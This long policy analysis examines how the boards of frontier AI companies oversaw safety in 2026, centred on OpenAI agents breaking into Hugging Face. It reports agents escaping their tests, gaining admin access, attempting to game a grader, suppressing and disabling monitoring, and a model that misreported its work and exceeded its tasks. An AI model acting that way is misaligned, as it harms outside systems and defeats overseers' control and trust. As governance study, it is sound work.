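Independent directors have more leverage when Zuckerberg wants something for himself, because Delaware courts can examine a controlling shareholder's own deals more strictly, and approval by a committee of independent directors makes such a deal easier to defend. In 2016 such a committee at Meta, then named Facebook, approved a new class of non-voting shares that would have let Zuckerberg sell stock while keeping control. Shareholders sued, and court filings quoted text messages in which a committee member,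 the investor Marc Andreessen, coached Zuckerberg during the negotiations. The company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial.

That case shows why formal independence isn't enough. Andreessen was not a Facebook executive, but he was helping Zuckerberg, with whom the committee was supposed to negotiate. In autumn 2026, according to The Legal 500, a new suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery challenged another reorganisation of Meta's shares intended to preserve Zuckerberg's control. These suits protect shareholders' money and votes. No similar process requires Zuckerberg to get independent directors' approval before releasing a model, although such decisions matter most for safety.

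### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, the year he sued OpenAI for betraying its charitable purpose, but the change was not widely known until 2025. It probably made little difference to xAI's daily work, since shareholders can rarely enforce a public benefit duty. But it showed how easily a company can abandon such a commitment when its founder controls the votes and no separate body has to agree.

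SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and the listing concentrated power with Musk, who is also its chief executive. The Reuters report in The Straits Times contrasts this with Anthropic, where Dario Amodei needs at least three other founders to direct the Class F vote. Musk needs no such agreement to decide whether SpaceX's directors keep their seats, so directors who opposed the release of an xAI model could lose theirs.

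These directors also oversee much besides AI, including rockets that carry astronauts. If a model had a serious problem, they would have to divide their time between it and problems that are easier to see. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so they aren't subject to Delaware's duty of oversight either. Texas courts would have to decide how much supervision to expect of them.

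### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, arguing that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 it combined the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind is a subsidiary and has no independent board that can overrule its owner. The board with real authority is that of Alphabet, Google's parent. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. They can replace Alphabet's directors if they agree, but neither can do it alone.

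Having a parent company gives Google DeepMind some advantages. Alphabet earns enough from advertising to survive a long delay to a model, and it already has internal auditors who could examine DeepMind's safety work. But Alphabet's directors are further from that work than the directors of a company that mainly develops AI. DeepMind's managers and then Google's must pass on a bad test result before it reaches the directors, who also receive reports on search, video and cloud computing. If DeepMind had won its independence, it might at least have had a board whose main job was to ask about its models.

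### What independent directors can do

An independent director at Meta, SpaceX or Alphabet can still make a danger harder to ignore. Directors can ask for test results in writing, press for a committee that meets outside evaluators without management present, and have their objections recorded in the minutes. If a founder overrules them, investigators or courts may later read those records. Some founders will also listen, because they chose these directors for their advice or want to avoid a public fight.

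If that fails, a director can resign. When a director of a listed US company leaves over a disagreement about its operations or policies, the company must disclose the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote explaining it. This rule has covered Anthropic's directors since its shares began trading. OpenAI wasn't listed in 2023, so directors who resigned then would have had to make the disagreement public themselves. A director can't stop a release by resigning, and may be barred by confidentiality from describing the test that caused the dispute. But the director can still warn regulators, employees and investors that someone who saw the evidence was unwilling to stay.

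## What did boards do in 2026 when safety problems arose?

In 2026, the boards of frontier AI companies mostly oversaw decisions that other people made and announced. In February, when Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, its safety policy called for its directors' approval. In July, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review. OpenAI then paused training more than once, released one powerful model and withheld another. In its statements, OpenAI mostly attributes these decisions to the company as a whole, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee asked for them, approved them or heard about them afterwards.

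### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. It dropped that promise in the policy that took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

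Under Anthropic's previous policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, its directors share responsibility for the change. The trustees had less influence because their consent wasn't required. They had also elected only two directors by the end of 2025, so they could not have relied on their appointees to block the change.

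The argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may let less careful competitors take the lead. The argument against it is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue development.

Anthropic later slowed down without having promised to. It delayed the start of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek technology site InfoCom in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This suggests that a company can be cautious without binding itself in advance. But with a written commitment, directors and outsiders know when a pause is due. Without one, they can't easily identify pauses that should have happened but didn't.

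### The Hugging Face breach

During a test of hacking skills in July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

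The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. If a director had asked them on 6 July whether the problem was under control, they would probably have said yes in good faith and been wrong. In 2023 the directors complained that the chief executive withheld information. This time the information seems to have stopped much lower in the company, where a committee's power to demand reports from executives doesn't help much.

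Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives a separate warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees were anonymous, but the newspaper had seen the messages.

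OpenAI's own findings support the employees' concern. The company had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this software was not running on the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

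Marcus, a critic of the industry, wanted OpenAI to replace its management and the directors to be held liable if they did nothing. Their liability would depend heavily on whether any of them saw the emails, and the summary doesn't cover whether any of them did.

### Who found out, and when the board knew

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, still unaware of its role, asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected agents attacking OpenAI's systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. By then Hugging Face had contained the breach and someone had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO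 asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible, a day after making the connection. The company deserves some credit for acting quickly, but Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the Safety and Security Committee on its new security controls, so the committee's members presumably knew about the breach by 21 July. OpenAI did not say when it first briefed the committee, or whether the committee had heard about the June alert or the compromise of 5 July. The technical report says that teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, but describes the committee's oversight only in general terms.

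OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The outside researchers who reviewed the attack told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Directors who relied on OpenAI's staff in July would probably have heard the earlier explanation, so the outside review gave them information that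 management had not.

But the reviewers did not look into how OpenAI had handled the warnings. Although they took no payment from OpenAI, they focused on 7 to 13 July at the company's request. Their scope statement, quoted in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, excluded the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI said in its technical report that it was still reviewing how it responded to such incidents.

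Above all, the directors needed to know why the warnings in May and June had no effect. The committee could have commissioned an investigation, and may have done so privately. METR later called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI agents' misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI may also have weakened one of the committee's sources of information. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

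### Training pauses and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities, a threshold none of its models had reached before. It had concluded this only the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

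OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks and was meant to strengthen security after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold but judged its safeguards good enough for release.

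The table lists some of the decisions from June to September and the people OpenAI's accounts connect with each one.

| Date | Decision | Person or group named |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the hacking test continue after an alert | On-call response staff |
| 7 July | Resume hacking tests after rebuilding the compromised service | None |
| 25 July | Stop all training and use of the research model behind most of the breach | None |
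| August | Pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks | None |
| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | None |
| 1 September | Judge Astra's safeguards good enough for release | None |
| 28 September | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | The head of safety systems, who explained the decision |

The directors may have been involved even though they weren't named. Companies normally announce decisions in their own name, and the committee was receiving regular briefings during much of this period. But outsiders can't tell whether any director had to agree to the decision on 28 August that the new protections were good enough to restart OpenAI's largest run.

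OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after its first warning about the model. The company restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. One test used simulated versions of the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July breach. In that test, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

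That result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the breach and ran it itself. A committee member would want to know how Astra behaved in situations less like July's, and whether it could detect that it was being tested.

*OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report reposted on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says the committee had the final say over Astra's release, which fits its formal powers. It adds that the chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. A user uploaded the article, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the general picture. The directors may have questioned managers for weeks or approved the release quickly. Christiano joined the committee six days too late to vote on it.

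### The model OpenAI withheld

In late September, OpenAI again halted training of some of its most advanced models (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). InfoCom links the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent in training reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had restarted its largest run only about a month before the pause, so the August protections were probably not yet good enough.

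OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

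This is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will give up a product for safety. OpenAI found the problem before customers did and announced its decision a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. But the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, had added two more models the week before, and said that others would follow soon.

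Jain explained the decision, but that doesn't show who made it. The committee may have refused the model, or managers may have dropped it before the committee reviewed it. Managers might also have withdrawn it because they expected the committee to object. The committee would then have influenced the decision without using its power, as often happens when people take a veto seriously.

OpenAI explained its process in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" leaves open which decisions the directors must see.

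### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI therefore knew about the access when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and waited at least ten days after learning of it to tell the Australian government. It may have needed some of that time to establish what the model had done. But it had told Hugging Face about its role on the day it made the connection, perhaps because Hugging Face was already investigating and had evidence pointing to OpenAI. If the government didn't know about the access, it lost time it could have used to check whether anyone's records were at risk.

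These dates don't show when OpenAI's directors learned of the problem. If the committee knew before Astra's release, its members should have asked why the company hadn't yet told the government. If it didn't know, either staff were still checking what had happened or management had failed to pass on the kind of incident the committee was reviewing. On 28 July OpenAI had said that its review had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. If the Medicare access changed that assessment, the directors would have needed to know promptly.

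### What other developers disclosed

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The dates do not show whether Anthropic knew about the breaches in April or found them only when it reviewed old tests in July. If it knew in April, it stayed silent for about three months. If OpenAI's announcement prompted the review, it led to a useful check, but Anthropic's own monitoring had missed the breaches when they happened.

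Google had taken part in an earlier joint exercise with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much unpublished information for a report, published in May, on AI agents that companies use internally. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped their test environments, gave themselves extra permissions or tried to cover their tracks.

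The report came about two months before the Hugging Face breach, and it gave directors at all four companies a good reason to ask whether their own tests were secure. OpenAI's directors would have had the most to learn from asking, because the company's agents were already misusing an internal service that month. Nothing public shows that any of the four boards followed up on the report. A director could reasonably have thought that the problem was known and that people who understood it were handling it, but OpenAI's leaders seem to have thought the same on 6 July.

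### The dismissed researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on it too. The three put their case to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

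They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press and said their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email to an executive because IT had failed to remove her access to the executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes. They had also heard rumours that a board-level memo had been shared, but said OpenAI never raised this with them. This is only their side, and OpenAI may have had reasons that it can't discuss publicly.

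The letter matters for oversight whether or not the dismissals were justified. Balesni wrote that he had worked with board members on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Directors who talk to researchers directly can get information without relying on the chief executive, which OpenAI's directors badly needed to do in 2023. If the remaining researchers now think they could lose their jobs over such contacts, the committee will hear less from them. It could ask them privately whether they think this, and would learn more if it promised to protect those who answered.

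The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

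thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even so, the assessors will study models during training and internal use, the stages at which OpenAI's monitoring failed in the summer. Directors could learn a great deal from them, especially if they hear the findings before OpenAI asks for any redactions.

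### Did self-governance work?

The case that self-governance worked rests mainly on what OpenAI did after July. It paused training, delayed its most important model and withheld another. It published a 37-page account of its own failures and let outsiders publish a 91-page report that made it look worse in places. A company that cared only about speed would have done much less. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says the pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether its rivals were applying comparable standards.

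The argument that self-governance failed starts with decisions OpenAI made before the breach. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, points out that OpenAI chose to build a model with these abilities, decided how to test it and deliberately left safeguards off. He considers the breach a foreseeable failure of private decision-making. Hugging Face's systems had already been harmed by the time OpenAI's managers took the risk seriously enough to stop. Leaving safeguards off is a normal way to measure what a model can do, so that choice alone was not reckless. Continuing to test after the warnings, with so little monitoring, is much harder to defend.

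Both cases mostly show how management acted. The directors' strongest power is to stop executives who want to go ahead, and no public evidence from 2026 shows them using it. OpenAI's executives say they chose to pause and to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, so we can't tell from these decisions what would have happened if the executives had wanted to launch and the committee had disagreed.

OpenAI was also much more careful about releases than about its own tests. Before a release, staff must collect evidence and someone must approve the release, which gives staff an occasion to raise bad results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a routine test of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and on-call staff could let the test continue without asking anyone senior. OpenAI has since told responders to pause such work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert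 is false. That rule would probably have stopped the test in June, and it doesn't depend on the board hearing about the problem in time.

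## What do outside rules add to a board's own oversight?

Outside rules mainly make frontier AI developers document and report more. California and the European Union already require them to describe how they manage the most serious risks and to report some incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Directors can use these descriptions and reports, but the company still decides whether to train or release a model. Of the authorities that enforce these rules, only the European Commission has explicit power to take a model off its market, and it doesn't approve models before they go on sale there.

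### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all appear to meet both conditions.

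Each of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The company must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure its staff carry out the framework.

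The law lets each company choose those practices. It doesn't require a board committee, an internal auditor or a risk officer, so a developer whose chief executive makes every safety decision could comply by describing that arrangement accurately. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks if they publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days. A manager who loosened a threshold to suit a new model would have to justify the change publicly, but perhaps only after the model was released.

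SB 53 does cover internal use, the stage that OpenAI supervised worst in 2026. A developer's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the company's controls. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office can't order a company to stop.

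The whistleblower rules may help directors most. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and must update them every month on its response. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

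OpenAI's outside directors had no such anonymous channel in 2023. A member of the review panel who knew that it had approved one GPT-4 enhancement rather than three would have had to risk their own job by approaching a director. Today a report through the anonymous channel should reach the directors even if the chief executive doesn't want it to.

But quarterly reporting can be too slow for an AI company. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks after the alert of 27 June 2026, so a report filed on the day of the alert could have reached the directors long after the damage. The protection also has limits, since it covers disclosures to the authorities and to certain people inside the company but generally not conversations with outside researchers or journalists. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October described their outside contacts as part of their work, which is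 not the same as making a protected disclosure.

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face breach. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI's agents met that description, so California's reporting rule may not have covered the best-known loss of control so far.

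The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. The fine alone would hardly change a decision about a major release, although executives may care more about the publicity and the lawsuit that come with it.

SB 53 probably also strengthens shareholders' claims under Delaware law for failed oversight when directors knew that managers were ignoring the company's safety framework. A large developer that ignores its framework is now breaking California law as well as its own policy.

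### New York, Illinois and the question of auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report any safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

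New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to oversee these developers. The office could matter more than the higher fines, because officials who read every company's framework can notice when one is unusually vague, while directors see only their own company's.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could then have argued in court that a particular release was illegal because of the danger. The negotiated version dropped that prohibition, so a developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports honestly can release a very risky model without breaking the act.

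Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to hire an outsider to check that it follows its framework. SB 53 only requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors, even if they use them very little. SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would address this gap. Directors would then hear from someone other than management whether the company was following its framework. An annual audit is slow for this industry, though, because a developer may release several major models between audits.

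Auditors also need oversight, because an auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy, and directors without technical training may not notice a lenient audit. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed this weakness. SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to set safety standards and certify that developers met them. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither became law that year.

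### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

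The act says little about boards, but the code of practice that accompanies it covers them in some detail. Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance by other means.

Signatories to the code must decide who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The board or another suitable independent body can take the oversight role, and it must receive that assurance. This structure resembles the three lines model that many banks use. The code also requires companies to give everyone with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. This matters for OpenAI's Safety and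 Security Committee, which had no publicly identifiable staff of its own in September 2026. But "appropriate" is vague, and a company could argue that help from management's employees is enough.

A signatory must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the European market. Independent evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions. If the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to file a first report. By that standard, OpenAI would have been late in telling Australia about the access to its Medicare portal, which it waited at least ten days to do. But it isn't clear that the five-day rule covers experimental models not offered in Europe, and the worst incidents of 2026 involved such models.

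The Commission can do much more than the American states if a company doesn't comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe.

These powers change the advice a board receives. A general counsel can tell directors that releasing a poorly tested model might shut the company out of a whole market, and even a director focused entirely on profit would accept that as a reason to delay. But the company could also release the model only outside Europe, so the rules protect other countries less reliably.

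### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to four layers of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the layers. First, companies monitor what their models can do during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that problems are fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees all this and receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator.

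For a director, this design is better than anything in the state laws. The internal team and the outside auditor both report to the committee, so it no longer has to rely on the chief executive's account. With such reports in June 2026, a committee might have learned about the improvised message board at OpenAI, if the team or the auditor had found it. The committee must also make sure that the company fixes the problems they find, so directors have a reason to ask about them again at the next meeting.

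But the accord is much weaker as a commitment than as a design. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Business Standard pointed out that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies agreed to develop standards together, but when they signed, they had no deadline and faced no penalty for doing nothing. The accord leaves open whether Congress or the states should later write its terms into law.

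The deadlines came later, on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories and the White House announced the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they would implement controls on their models. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim to" have its independent board committee meet by then to review the company's compliance.

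The companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first an auditor may have to judge controls without an agreed measure. A board committee that meets in early January would have the same problem. The companies also strongly influence the standards their own auditors will apply. Still, because of the December meeting, outsiders can check whether each company has met the January date it accepted for naming an auditor.

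OpenAI and Anthropic had the least left to do under the accord. OpenAI formed its committee in 2024, and in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Anthropic named a safety and risk committee in its October prospectus. Google, Meta and xAI had scored 10% or less for board risk committees in SaferAI's assessment of their safety frameworks, so they probably had more to set up. At Meta and xAI's parent, SpaceX, a founder could also remove committee members who caused trouble, and the accord doesn't protect members from removal.

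The table compares the instruments from a director's position.

| Instrument | Dates | What directors gain | Who checks the company | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff warnings at least every quarter | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | A published framework to hold managers to | New state office and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
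| EU AI Act and code | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Assurance that risk controls are adequate, if the company signed the code | European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
| White House Accord | First steps due by 31 December 2026 | Reports from an internal team and an outside auditor | An auditor the company hires | None |

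The voluntary accord would inform directors best, but it is also the arrangement they could ignore with the fewest consequences. That may change indirectly, because a state or federal agency could accuse a company of deceiving the public if it falsely announced that it had met the accord's terms. California is now testing a similar idea in court against OpenAI.

### The investigations of OpenAI

Several authorities began demanding documents from OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence, after a group of states had written to the company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena in October. He said at the time that companies could be legally accountable for cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release.

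The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into AI companies over the summer. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It is looking for breaches of consumer protection law, so it will probably focus on whether the companies' safety claims to customers were true. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for years and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

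Delaware's subpoena is especially significant because the state's Department of Justice spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan before agreeing in October 2025 not to object. It served the investigative subpoena a year later, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Attorney General Kathy Jennings had accepted the restructuring partly because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have real authority over the company's business. She can now investigate whether it did. She could ask for the committee's minutes, the papers managers sent it, and the date its members first heard about the June alert, none of which OpenAI has published.

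A director already has the right to ask for the same documents as a state investigator, and can do so more quickly. But directors may be reluctant to ask colleagues hard questions, and they sometimes share the blame for what went wrong. An investigator has neither problem, but usually arrives after the harm and knows less about the technology.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI signed its agreements with the outside assessors. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety and describes the Hugging Face attack as foreseeable.

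The state's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and watched them closely. According to the complaint, the company failed to follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. The state argues that this made the assurances misleading.

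If a court agrees, ignoring a developer's published safety policy would become riskier. Directors would have a legal reason to ask whether staff follow the policy, not just whether it is sensible. Companies could respond by promising less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they can still write it vaguely.

The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the state's reasoning that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. Public nuisance law traditionally dealt with problems such as blocked roads and foul air. California's courts have extended it before, and in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) an appeal court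 upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. The paint those companies had sold was still poisoning children, whereas OpenAI can argue that its breach ended in July and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

The state argues that the danger continues. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). Not all of these were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. The complaint also describes the 20 September incident, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. That would be a worrying delay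 so soon after the company had promised tighter controls.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This behavior looks closer than the Hugging Face breach to the deception that SB 53 requires developers to report. The first page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but Bonta could bring SB 53 into the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

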